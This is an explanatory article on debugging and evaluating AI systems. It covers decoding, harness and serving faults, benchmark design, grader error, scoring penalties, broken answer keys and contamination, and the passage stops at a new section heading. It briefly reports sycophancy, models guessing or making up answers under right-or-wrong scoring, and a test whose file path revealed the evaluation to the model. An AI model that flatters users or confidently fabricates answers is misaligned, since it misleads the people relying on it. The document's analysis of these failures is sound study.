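# Finding, reproducing and correcting errors in AI systems

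## What counts as an error in an AI system

A large language model is a program that continues text by computing which words are likely to come next. An AI system is the model plus everything else that shapes its output, including the instructions a company writes, the documents, the tools and the machines that run it all. Companies use these systems to answer customers, write code and, increasingly, take actions such as issuing refunds. Few of the systems' errors crash anything, and many disappear when someone repeats the request, so engineers have had to adapt older debugging methods.

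An error is an output or action that departs from a standard someone can name, such as the facts, a specification, a company policy or the user's request. This is close to ordinary engineering usage. The entry *error* (2024) in Electropedia, the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary, defines an error as a gap between the value a system computes and the value that is true, specified or theoretically correct.

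Dependability engineers use the word "error" differently. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes faults, errors and failures. A fault is the cause, such as a bug or a broken chip. An error is the bad internal state that the fault produces, and a failure is the event in which the user receives wrong service. People who work on AI systems usually say "error" to mean what the paper calls a failure. In the paper's terms, a system can also meet its specification and still fail because the specification described the job badly, a problem that matters a good deal for language models.

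### How a language model produces text

Text enters the model as tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. The model takes all the tokens so far (the context) and computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax formula turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one. Software called the decoder then selects one token and adds it to the context, and the process repeats for each new token, hundreds of times for a long answer.

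Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a toy case. The context is "refund order please", and the vocabulary has four entries, each one an action for a customer-support system: look up the order, escalate the case, ask for clarification, deny the request. The scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The probability of entry $i$ with score $z_i$ is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

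where $T$ is the temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the distribution. At $T = 1$ the four probabilities are 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019. At $T = 0.5$ the lookup rises to 0.869, and at $T = 2$ it drops to 0.453.

A greedy decoder takes the top token, so here it looks up the order every time. A sampling decoder draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities. At $T = 1$ it does something else in more than a third of runs, and in about one run in fifty it denies the request. Many decoders first discard the least likely tokens. Top-p sampling, for example, keeps only the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to a threshold. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) gives 0.99 or 0.999 as typical thresholds for Claude models. A threshold of 0.99 would discard nothing in the toy case, since the first three tokens' probabilities add up to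 only 0.981.

Nothing in this loop checks whether the text is true. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open-source model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and requested that it answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

They also proved that training itself leads to some errors of this sort. If the model's own probabilities are used to label each statement in an even mix of valid and false ones, the rate at which the model generates errors is at least roughly twice the rate at which it mislabels those statements. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't tell true ones from false ones unless they appeared in its training text. If a fifth of the birthdays in that text appear exactly once, the expected error rate on birthdays is at least a fifth, even when every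 sentence in the text is true. A wrong birthday can therefore be explained without finding a bug. The bound applies to models that have completed only the first stage of training, and it doesn't make errors inevitable, since a model that answered "I don't know" to everything would make none.

### The layers around the model

A harness, the software around the model, assembles the context that the model receives. Besides the customer's question, the context usually includes the company's standing instructions (the system prompt), the conversation so far, descriptions of the available tools and, in systems with retrieval grounding, documents that a search found relevant to the question. When the model's output has the form of a tool call, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the context and starts another round. A system that works towards a goal in this way is called an agent. The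 serving layer underneath routes requests to machines, groups them into batches and runs the model's calculations.

Any of these layers can cause errors while the model's weights, the learned numbers that fix its behaviour, stay exactly as they were. In spring 2026 users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes, all of them outside the model:

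- Engineers had lowered the default amount of reasoning before an answer.
- A bug deleted the record of earlier reasoning on every turn, when it should have done so once, after an idle hour.
- A new line in the system prompt limited the text between tool calls to 25 words.

In 2025, Anthropic described three faults in the systems that run its models. One sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. Another, a misconfiguration of the TPUs (Google's AI chips), raised the probability of tokens that didn't fit the context, so Thai or Chinese characters turned up in answers to English questions. The third, a compiler bug, sometimes dropped the most probable token.

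### One wrong sentence, four causes

Suppose a shop accepts returns for 30 days. A customer who bought headphones five weeks ago asks whether they can still be returned, and the shop's AI system answers, "Yes, you have 60 days to return your headphones." Here are four ways the system could have produced that answer.

1. Someone added a line to the system prompt for a Christmas promotion, extending returns to 60 days, and nobody took it out in January. The fix is to delete the line.
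2. The instructions are fine, but the search found an old policy page and missed the current one. The fix is to take the old page out of the index, or to make the search prefer recent pages.
3. The shop gives paying members 60 days, and the order-lookup tool reported this customer as a member because it reads the wrong column of the database. A programmer has to repair the tool.
4. The context held the right policy and "30" had by far the highest probability, but a fault like Anthropic's compiler bug dropped the top token and the decoder took the runner-up. The fix is to roll back or repair the serving software.

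The sentence is identical in all four cases, so telling them apart requires looking at what went into the context and what the tools returned.

A fifth possible fix is to add a line to the prompt saying that the return window is 30 days. This might well stop the model from producing the sentence, but it would leave the old policy page in place to spoil answers to other questions, deny real members their 60 days, and leave the serving fault unrepaired. Anthropic's engineers used a similar workaround in December 2024 for a problem in which the top token went missing at temperature zero. In August 2025 they repaired what they took to be the root cause and removed the workaround, which turned out to have been hiding a deeper bug.

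### Kinds of error

Errors also differ in which standard they break, and that decides who is able to judge them.

A factual error, such as the 60-day answer, conflicts with the world or with a document, and anyone with the right record can check it. An output can fail to follow instructions even if every statement in it is true, as when a customer asks for one line in Spanish and gets three paragraphs in English. A single output can contain both kinds of error. The birthdays DeepSeek gave were wrong, and giving them also violated the request to answer only if the answer was known. The right output was abstention, meaning a refusal to answer or a statement that the answer is unknown.

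Wrong actions are a separate kind of error because an agent's output changes something outside the conversation. Hydari and Iqbal compare a database query that selects customers whose status is "active" with one that selects "active" or "pending". The text barely differs, but the second query can return a different set of customers. Vinay (2025), in *Failure Modes in LLM Systems*, separates calls to tools that don't exist, which show up as soon as the harness tries to run them, from outputs that are valid in form but break a business rule. The latter raise no alarm and are probably more worrying.

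AI systems can also make errors of manner. The best known is sycophancy, which is agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interest. For example, when a customer asks whether an overpriced warranty is a good idea, the system might praise their foresight without saying anything false. Companies seldom write down a standard for manner, which makes it hard to establish that an error has occurred.

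Vinay lists fifteen failure modes, sorted by whether they arise in the model's reasoning, in the input and context, or in the surrounding system. The list omits sycophancy. This scheme classifies errors by cause, and errors that break the same standard can have different causes. An error record therefore needs both the standard broken and the cause. The "60 days" answer, for example, is a factual error in all four versions of the story but has a different cause in each.

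### Why ordinary debugging does not transfer directly

A programmer who gets a bug report for conventional software tries to reproduce the failure, find the faulty statement, change it and run the program again. Each step is harder with a language model.

If "60 days" comes from the model itself, no line of code contains the number. The behaviour arises from billions of weights acting together, and engineers can't routinely open a file and correct one fact. But the software around the model can also cause errors, and these can be fixed in the code. The Claude Code bug that deleted earlier reasoning was an error of this kind, and so is a lookup tool that reads the wrong column. Much of the early work on an error goes into finding out whether it comes from faulty code.

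The output also varies between runs, which is called nondeterminism. In the toy case above, the system denies the request about 2% of the time, so an engineer who repeats the request ten times has a roughly four-in-five chance of seeing no denial. Greedy decoding removes the random draw, but numerical differences between servers and changes in live data can still alter the result. Conventional software also has this problem. Avižienis and colleagues describe "elusive" faults, which depend on rare combinations of conditions, and they held that most of the faults left in large, complex software are of this type. A sampling decoder, however, varies its output on purpose, so an error can appear even when every component works as its designers intended.

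People often disagree about the right answer. Testers have long called the difficulty of deciding whether an output is correct the oracle problem. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026), a study of failures reported by users of open-source models, describes a shift in what counts as a bug, from numerical errors that anyone can verify to faults of meaning or behaviour that are partly a matter of judgement. For example, no component malfunctioned when Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning setting. In Anthropic's own tests, the lower setting gave slightly worse results much faster on most tasks, and the company considered that a fair trade. Users disagreed, and after a month Anthropic reversed the change and called it the wrong tradeoff.

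Finally, a wrong answer returns no error code. When a web server fails, it usually sends an error code such as 400 or 500, which monitoring software counts. A fluent but false answer arrives with code 200, which means success, so the software doesn't count it as a failure. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of failures in the software that connects applications to model providers, rates these silent failures as the most dangerous.

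Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, reports a case from a personal-assistant agent. A logging bug saved an error page (code 400) into a store of material for a news digest. The model took the error text as its source and wrote an industry analysis about a "Hugging Face platform crisis" (Hugging Face hosts AI models), which the system sent to its user as a routine update. There was no such crisis, and every automated test passed. Over eight weeks, Wu documented 22 incidents with a silent phase, which lasted from 13 hours to 60 days. A person reading the output caught about 70% of the silent failures. The study covers one system with one human operator, Wu selected the incidents for being silent, and an AI model drafted the paper under Wu's supervision, so the 70% figure shouldn't be generalized. But the mechanism looks general, because a program that turns whatever it receives into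 good prose will do the same with an error message.

### Detecting, reproducing, correcting, rechecking

Work on an error follows four steps that predate language models. Avižienis and colleagues describe them as verification, diagnosis, correction, and a second verification to check that the repair did no damage elsewhere. For AI systems, reproducing the error takes up so much of the diagnosis that it deserves its own step.

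Detection should produce a case, which consists of the exact request, the output, the standard it broke and, if possible, the trace (the ordered record of every step the system took). A complaint that the assistant "has got worse" isn't a case yet. Anthropic received many such complaints in 2025, and at first its engineers couldn't tell them from the normal variation in user feedback. Privacy controls also limited the engineers' access to the relevant conversations.

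Reproduction turns the case into a test with stated conditions and a measured rate. For example, engineers might find that the answer gives 60 days in 14 of 20 runs with the old policy page in the context, and in none of 20 without it. They can act on this result because it points to a layer of the system. Sometimes engineers have to act without reproducing the error. Anthropic could not reproduce its compiler bug on Claude Sonnet 4, but rolled back the change there as a precaution.

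Correction produces a changed system and a prediction of what the change will do. The recheck runs the test on the new version, repeatedly if the output varies, along with tests of things that worked before, because any change can cause a regression, a fall in quality somewhere else. Broader tests can find more regressions. Anthropic tested the 25-word limit in Claude Code's prompt internally for weeks without seeing a regression. One test showed a 3% drop only later, when engineers removed prompt lines one at a time and ran a broader set of tests.

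The new test then stays in the collection, where it can detect the same error if it returns. It is less clear how well the test protects against other errors. Wu reviewed 15 incidents and found that the agent's automated rule checks had prevented none of them the first time, but could block 87% from happening again once the lessons of each incident were built in.

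## Measuring errors with benchmarks before release

Tests built from past incidents catch errors that somebody has already found. To estimate how often a system will err on other requests, a company needs a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The system's error rate on the benchmark is the share of tasks on which it errs. This rate depends on how the testers define an error, which tasks they pick, how they grade the outputs, what harness they put around the model and how often they run it. Making any of these choices carelessly can change the error rate by more than the difference between two versions of the system.

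### Choosing the error and the tasks

For the shop's returns assistant, "gives wrong answers" is too vague to grade. A usable definition of an error would be an answer that states a different return window from the one the current policy gives the customer. Two people with the policy and the order record should then agree about nearly every output. If they don't, the definition needs more work before testing. This definition is too narrow to cover rudeness or a refund to the wrong card, so each of those needs its own definition and error rate.

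Benchmark tasks should resemble the requests the system will get. A shop with a few years of customer emails can draw a random sample of them, remove the personal details and have someone write down the right outcome for each. Tasks that developers invent tend to be too clean, whereas real customers misspell things, ask two questions at once and forget the order number. The sample also needs questions that the shop's documents don't answer, where the right output is to abstain. Without them, the benchmark can't expose a system that never abstains.

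Random sampling works badly for rare requests. If paying members send 2% of the emails, a sample of 500 will contain only about ten from members. The testers can draw extra member emails, but then they have to weight the results. Suppose they test 300 emails from non-members and 200 from members, and find error rates of 4% and 20%. The overall error rate in use would be 0.98 × 4% + 0.02 × 20%, or about 4.3%. Pooling all 500 results unweighted would give 10.4%.

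### Graders

The simplest grader checks whether the output exactly matches a stored answer. This suits multiple-choice questions. It would work poorly for the shop, because a stored answer of "30 days" doesn't match "thirty days" or "until 14 March". Testers can require a fixed format, but then the score also measures how well the system follows formatting instructions.

A grading program can check more than a text string. In FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, the model submits a short Python function that returns its answer, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. In SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source software, the model changes the code to fix the bug, and the grader runs two sets of tests on the result. The first set fails on the original code and should pass after a correct fix. The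 second set already passed on the original code and should still pass, which guards against regressions. For an agent, a program can check what happened outside the conversation, such as whether a refund reached the right account. Programs are fast and consistent, but they check only what their developers thought to include.

People are the natural graders for sycophancy because they can judge both meaning and manner, but they are slow and expensive. They also disagree with each other, so several people should grade the same outputs, without knowing which version of the system produced them.

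The fourth option is to give another language model the output and a set of grading instructions. Model graders can mark thousands of free-text answers in an afternoon, and they are common. Kalai and colleagues surveyed ten popular benchmarks in 2025 and found that four used one. They warn that a model grader may accept a confident wrong answer as correct, which is a serious flaw when the purpose is to count such answers.

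The shop could sensibly grade outputs with a program where possible, use a model to grade the rest, and have people regrade a random sample of the model's grades to measure how often it is wrong.

### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

Two numbers describe how a grader errs. Its sensitivity is the share of real errors that it flags, and its specificity is the share of correct outputs that it passes. If the true error rate is $r$, the grader flags the real errors it catches plus the correct outputs it wrongly rejects:

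$$\text{observed} = r \times \text{sensitivity} + (1 - r)(1 - \text{specificity})$$

Solving for $r$ gives the correction:

$$r = \frac{\text{observed} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Suppose the grader flags 10% of the shop's outputs and has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%. The true error rate is then 0.05/0.75, or about 6.7%. In 1,000 outputs, the grader would catch 53 of the 67 real errors and wrongly flag 47 of the 933 correct outputs, so nearly half the flagged outputs would be correct.

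When errors are rare, the corrected error rate depends heavily on the specificity. If the testers estimated the 95% specificity from 200 correct outputs that people had checked, the real value could plausibly be between 92% and 98%, which gives a corrected error rate between 2.8% and 10.3%. At a specificity of 90%, false alarms alone would account for every flag. Checking a few hundred more correct outputs by hand may therefore improve the estimate more than running thousands of extra tasks.

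The formula also assumes that the grader judges both versions equally well. If a new version writes smoother, more confident answers, a model grader might miss more of its errors. The measured error rate would then fall even if the system made as many errors as before, so testers need to measure the grader's accuracy again after any large change to the system.

### Fixing the harness

A benchmark score measures a model together with its harness, and changing the harness can greatly change the score. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of them. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, reported two headline scores for the same model on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%.

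The 62.7% comes from ARC Prize's Standard harness, a minimal interface that is the same for every company's models. With this harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The 99.9% comes from the Provider Adapter harness, which uses features that OpenAI, the maker of GPT-6 Astra, designed for its own models. This harness keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and, when the conversation gets long, replaces the older part with a summary (compaction).

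The two headline scores also come from different reasoning settings. These are some of the results for each setting:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

At maximum effort, changing the harness raised the score by about 36 points and cut the cost of the run from $26,098 to $17,332. The amount of reasoning hardly affected the score with the Provider Adapter but affected it a lot with the Standard harness, where the model did better with no reasoning than with a little.

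OpenAI had already found the mechanism with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also discarded the oldest messages. With reasoning retained and compaction switched on, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI has an interest in the higher score, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra support the same conclusion. The Claude Code bug from spring 2026 accidentally had a similar effect.

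ARC Prize argues that the Standard harness's common interface allows fair comparison between companies' models, and that a future general intelligence should be able to manage under those conditions. OpenAI recommends the settings that match its own products. Both positions are reasonable because they answer different questions. But testers shouldn't compare a score from one harness with a score from the other, as people did with Astra. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, from the technology news site TNW, traces a widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. Only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. TNW had published the comparison itself. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% to Sol's 7.8%, which is still a very large gap.

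A company about to release a system should test it in the harness that customers will use, with the same system prompt, tools, search index and limits, and record the version of each. When it compares two models, it should keep everything else the same, unless each model will have its own harness after release.

### How many tasks and how many runs

A benchmark is a sample, so its score carries sampling error. For a score $p$ on $n$ independently drawn tasks, the usual 95% interval is

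$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

A score of 80% on 500 tasks has a 95% confidence interval of about ±3.5 percentage points, so the system's real success rate on requests of this kind could be 77% or 83%. FrontierMath's hardest tier has 43 problems, so each problem is worth 2.3 points, and a score near 50% has an interval of about ±15 points.

Comparing two versions takes more tasks than people tend to expect. Suppose a change to the prompt might have lowered the success rate from 80% to 77%, and the testers want an 80% chance of detecting a fall of that size (the test's power), with a 5% risk of a false alarm. The number of tasks they need is roughly

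$$n = \frac{7.85 \times \text{variance}}{(\text{difference})^2}$$

where 7.85 is $(1.96 + 0.84)^2$, from the normal-distribution values for those two requirements. If each version answers its own random sample, the variance is 0.80 × 0.20 + 0.77 × 0.23 = 0.337. Dividing by 0.03² leads to about 2,900 tasks per version.

Testing both versions on the same tasks greatly reduces the number of tasks needed, because tasks that both pass or both fail contribute nothing to the difference in their scores. If 10% of tasks flip, with 6.5% going from right to wrong and 3.5% from wrong to right, the variance of the per-task difference is 0.10 − 0.03², or about 0.099. The testers then need only about 860 tasks to detect this 3-point fall. With 500 tasks, a team can reliably detect a fall of about 4 points, compared with about 7 if it tests each version on a separate sample.

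Nondeterminism complicates the count of flips, because a task can switch between pass and fail even when the system hasn't changed. Suppose a system always solves 70% of the tasks, never solves 10%, and solves each of the remaining 20% half the time. Its average score is 80%, but two runs would disagree on half of the uncertain tasks on average, or 10% of the total. An engineer who changes the prompt and sees 10% of tasks flip may therefore be seeing only chance. An easy precaution is to run the old version twice first and count the flips.

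Repeated runs reduce uncertainty, but only up to a point. Ten runs of the imaginary system on the same 500 tasks narrow the interval from ±3.5 points to about ±3.0, and no number of further runs would get it below ±2.9. The remaining uncertainty comes from which tasks were sampled, and only more tasks can reduce it. A common mistake is to treat ten runs of 500 tasks as 5,000 separate tasks, which would give a misleadingly narrow interval of ±1.1. Repeated runs help more when comparing versions, because differences in difficulty between the tasks mostly cancel out and run-to-run randomness accounts for more of the remaining uncertainty.

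Benchmarks need repeated runs even with greedy decoding, because outputs can still vary between servers. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) recommend that evaluators with enough computing budget sample at a temperature above zero, run the benchmark several times, and report the mean accuracy and average answer length with error bars.

A benchmark of ordinary size cannot rule out rare but costly errors. If an agent handles 300 test refunds and sends none to the wrong person, its true error rate could still be as high as about 1% (the 95% upper limit is roughly $3/n$ after $n$ tests with no errors). For a shop that issues 10,000 refunds a month, that could mean 100 sent to the wrong person. The shop would need either a much larger test or a rule in the software that blocks such refunds.

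### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

So far the score has been the share of tasks with a correct output. This scoring treats "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer, and Kalai and colleagues argue that it helps explain why models keep making things up after developers have trained them not to. An abstention always scores 0, while a guess scores 1 if it is right. Even guessing someone's birthday at random, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. Developers choose models, data and training methods partly by these scores, so over time they select for guessing.

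The survey of ten popular benchmarks supports the first part of the argument, since nine gave no credit for abstaining. The exception, WildBench, has a model grade answers from 1 to 10, and under its instructions "I don't know" might score below a fair answer that contains made-up facts.

A benchmark that counts only correct answers rewards guessing. For example, two systems each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions, and a guess on any of the other 40 has a one in four chance of being right. The system that abstains on all 40 scores 60. The system that guesses gets 10 of them right and 30 wrong, so it scores 70 and ranks first.

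The remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers. Let a correct answer earn 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer $-L$. A system whose answer has probability $p$ of being right expects

$$p - (1-p)L$$

from answering. This exceeds zero only if $p > L/(1+L)$. To make $t$ the level of confidence above which answering pays, set $L/(1+L) = t$ and solve for the penalty:

$$L = \frac{t}{1-t}$$

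A threshold of 50% therefore requires a penalty of 1 point, 75% requires 3 and 90% requires 9. (The 2025 preprint mistakenly gives the penalty for 75% as 2.) With a penalty of 1, the guessing system drops to 40 points while the cautious one keeps its 60. With a penalty of 3, the guesser scores −20. If the threshold were only 20%, the penalty would be a quarter of a point and the guesser would score 62.5 to the cautious system's 60. This is the right result, because guesses with a 25% chance of being correct are above that threshold.

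India's JEE entrance exam has used penalties of this kind, as did earlier versions of the American SAT. The newer part of the proposal is to state the penalty in the question itself, so that the system can adjust how cautious it is. If the penalty is hidden, the system can't adjust to it, and the ranking depends on which systems' usual level of caution happens to suit the penalty the testers chose.

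In the peer-reviewed paper *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested a way to reduce wrong answers in Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They used SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Each model answered a question twice and abstained if it judged its two answers inconsistent. This reduced the number of wrong answers on all four models but also lowered their accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the improvement. Scores under "open rubrics", where questions state how they are scored, gave developers a reason to adopt it.

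The paper also compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA. The older o4-mini answers almost every question, and more than three quarters of its answers are wrong. GPT-5-mini often abstains and makes far fewer errors, but its accuracy is slightly lower. Under open rubrics, GPT-5-mini scores higher.

The evidence only partly supports the larger claim that scoring makes hallucination persist. The arithmetic is beyond dispute, and the experiment shows that the incentive exists in a benchmark people use, but neither measures how strongly developers respond to it. Developers have other reasons to reduce false answers, and the release of GPT-5-mini shows that a company will sometimes choose the more cautious model despite that incentive. Scoring is also one cause among several. *Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness* (2025) accepts the argument about incentives but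 also describes more technical causes, such as overconfidence and a pull towards patterns that are common in the training text.

The penalty also helps only if the system can estimate, at least roughly, when it is likely to be wrong. The 2025 preprint reproduces a chart of GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions before and after reinforcement learning, a later stage of training. The model's probabilities matched how often it was right before this stage, but matched less closely afterwards. Comparing two answers, as in the SimpleQA experiment, avoids relying on these probabilities, but it fails when a model gives the same wrong answer twice.

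Choosing $t$ is difficult because, as Kalai and colleagues concede, the harm an error does depends on the situation. Inventing the weight limit of an elevator does more harm than inventing the meaning of an acronym. Stating the threshold makes the scoring fair but not realistic, since customers don't say how sure they want the assistant to be. A company can partly solve this by choosing a threshold for its own use and putting it in the system prompt, both in the test and after release. Sorting responses into correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions is also crude. "Probably 30 days, but check your receipt" is neither an answer nor an abstention, and if the correct answer is 30 days, telling a customer 31 does less damage than telling them 60, though both count as wrong.

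Major benchmarks have been slow to change. One scoring rule in use gives +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, so answering raises the expected score only when the answer is more than 50% likely to be right. But FrontierMath's instructions, after its June 2026 revision, still give 0 points for both a wrong answer and no answer. This may do little harm in research mathematics, because a blind guess at a complicated object is almost never right. Abstentions matter much more in a customer-support system, and the shop running it should at least report correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately.

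### When the benchmark is wrong

Everything above assumes that the answer key is right. In 2026, audits of three leading benchmarks found that it often wasn't.

To make SWE-bench Verified, a cleaned-up version of the SWE-bench benchmark, OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 problems in 2024 and kept 500. By early 2026 the best scores were rising slowly, from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or to the benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them.

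The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the audited problems, was that the tests required some detail of the original programmer's solution. In one case the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions, so a model that fixes the bug but gives its function another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for functionality that the description didn't specify. For example, one problem came from a code change that fixed three separate issues, and the tests cover all three although the description covers only one.

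The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which were ones that a model had trouble with. It amounts to 82 problems, or about 16% of the benchmark's 500. If no system could pass those fairly, the highest fair score would be about 84%. The leading models were already at 81%, so further gains would have meant very little. The audit also could reveal little about the opposite fault, tests so lax that they accept a wrong solution, because problems with such tests would mostly be among those that models pass.

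OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor, and later audited it in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. OpenAI then had these reviewed in two ways. In the first, AI agents that could run the code examined the tasks and a researcher made the final judgement, marking 200 as broken. In the second, five experienced engineers reviewed each task, and 249 were marked as broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken, and it withdrew its recommendation.

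This audit did find lax tests, which the engineers named as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks and the agents in 4.1%. The best models' pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A pass rate of 80.3% is about 587 tasks, but if the engineers are right, only 482 tasks are sound, so at least 105 of the passes must be on broken tasks. Even by the agents' lower count of broken tasks, at least 56 must be. Some of these passes may be incomplete solutions that got through lax tests, and others may be correct solutions that happened to match a hidden requirement. Because the pass rate includes both, it is a poor measure of how many tasks the model really solved.

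FrontierMath had similarly widespread errors, although expert mathematicians had written and vetted its problems. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The figure rose after human review, and the corrected version, released on 12 June, fixed 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original set. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that the new version shows a significant increase in AI mathematical ability. That would make sense if some correct solutions had previously been marked wrong because of errors in the answer key.

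Repeating the runs doesn't fix faults like these, because a broken test produces the same wrong result every time. Adding more tasks of the same quality doesn't help either. The interval of ±3.5 points around a score on SWE-bench Verified covers only sampling error, not a fault that affects 16% of the tasks. The only remedy is to read the tasks. For a company's own benchmark, someone who knows the subject should check a random sample of failures for correct outputs that the grader rejected, and a random sample of passes for errors that it missed. Testers tend to skip the passes because people rarely complain about good scores.

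### Contamination

A benchmark score can also be too high because of contamination, which means that the benchmark's tasks or answers were in the model's training data. SWE-bench is especially prone to contamination because its problems and solutions come from public code that many developers train their models on.

OpenAI first noticed the problem when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company's engineers had judged almost impossible. One of these, a Django task, required a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the description didn't clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning mentioned that the parameter had appeared around Django 4.1. This information from the release notes let the model meet a requirement that a programmer without it would have had to guess. Contamination and broken tests therefore reinforce each other, because having seen the solution is a greater advantage when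 the description is worse.

To find out how much of the benchmark models had seen in training, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each task for up to 15 turns. GPT-5 could see the original solution, so a second model checked that its questions didn't reveal too much. All three models reproduced details of some tasks, which shows that they had seen part of the benchmark. Claude Opus 4.5 recalled a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini reproduced a task description and its fix from little more than the task's identifying number. The test didn't measure how much this exposure affected their scores, which would require comparing each model with the same model trained without that material.

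The usual defence against contamination is to keep the tasks private. Epoch AI has published only twelve of FrontierMath's 338 problems. But OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to a subset of it, so a developer whose models take the test may still have seen some of the private problems. Authors who publish their tasks can put them behind a password or include a canary string, a unique marker that lets developers find the pages and leave them out of training. A canary string works only if developers filter for it. In SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI found fewer and milder cases of contamination, and no model could reproduce a complete solution.

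A benchmark that a shop makes from its own emails is unlikely to be in anyone's training data, but the shop's engineers can contaminate it themselves. They might paste a few test emails into the system prompt as examples, or adjust the prompt fifty times and keep whichever wording scores best on the same 500 tasks. To guard against this, they can split the tasks in two, use one part for daily work, and run the other only when a version is ready for release. If the score rises on the working tasks but stays flat on the reserved ones, the engineers have fitted the prompt to the working tasks.

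## Recording what the system did

Testers can rerun a failed benchmark task under the conditions they fixed beforehand. A customer's complaint about last month's answer is harder to investigate, because the shop may since have edited the prompt, replaced a policy page or moved to a newer model. The engineer depends on the trace of that request. A good trace lets someone who did not help build the system see what went into the answer.

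### What a trace has to hold

Take the headphones again, where the shop's assistant gave the customer 60 days instead of 30. If he asked on 12 March 2026, a complete trace of the answer might look like this:

| Field | Value in this trace | What nobody could settle without it |
|---|---|---|
| Full input, including hidden instructions | The question, plus version 41 of the system prompt, which has no line about 60 days | Whether an old Christmas promotion caused the answer |
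| Model and harness versions | The exact model release and the harness build | Whether the error began with an update |
| Sampling settings and seed | Temperature 0.7, top-p 0.99, no seed | Whether to expect the same answer from a rerun |
| Retrieved passages, with document versions | Returns policy of June 2023: "60 days" | Whether the model misread the policy or got the wrong one |
| Tool calls and results | Order lookup: bought 5 February, not a member | Whether the tool mistook him for a member |
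| Filter decisions | Both filters passed the text unchanged | Whether a filter cut a warning out of the answer |
| Server and hardware | Server address and response ID; chip unknown | Whether the errors come from one group of machines |
| Timestamps | 14:02:07 to 14:02:10 | Which policy was in force, and what else had just changed |
| Final output | "Yes, you have 60 days to return your headphones." | Whether the customer really received that sentence |

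With all of this, the diagnosis takes a few minutes. The prompt has no errors, the lookup tool returned the correct customer information, and the search returned a policy page from 2023, which is the most likely cause. The trace shows what was in the context but not how the model used it, so the engineer still has to rerun the request without the old page to check.

The document version is easy to leave out. Suppose the trace held only a link to the policy page, and a colleague had since corrected the page. The engineer would follow the link, read "30 days" and conclude that the model had made up the 60-day figure. Vinay describes several similar mistakes, in which engineers blame the model for errors caused by conflicting instructions or a broken tool.

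Tool results can matter just as much. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) mentions AgentHarm, a test of whether agents carry out harmful tasks. Researchers noticed only later that its error messages contained a file path with the word "benchmark", which revealed to the model that it was being tested. A log of only the agent's own messages would not have included that file path.

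The shop can't fill in every field itself. If it rents the model from a provider, it can see the server's address but not which chip handled the request. This matters because two of the three serving faults Anthropic described in 2025 depended on which machines handled a request. The best the shop can do is keep the response ID and the time so the provider can look up the rest.

### Steps inside steps

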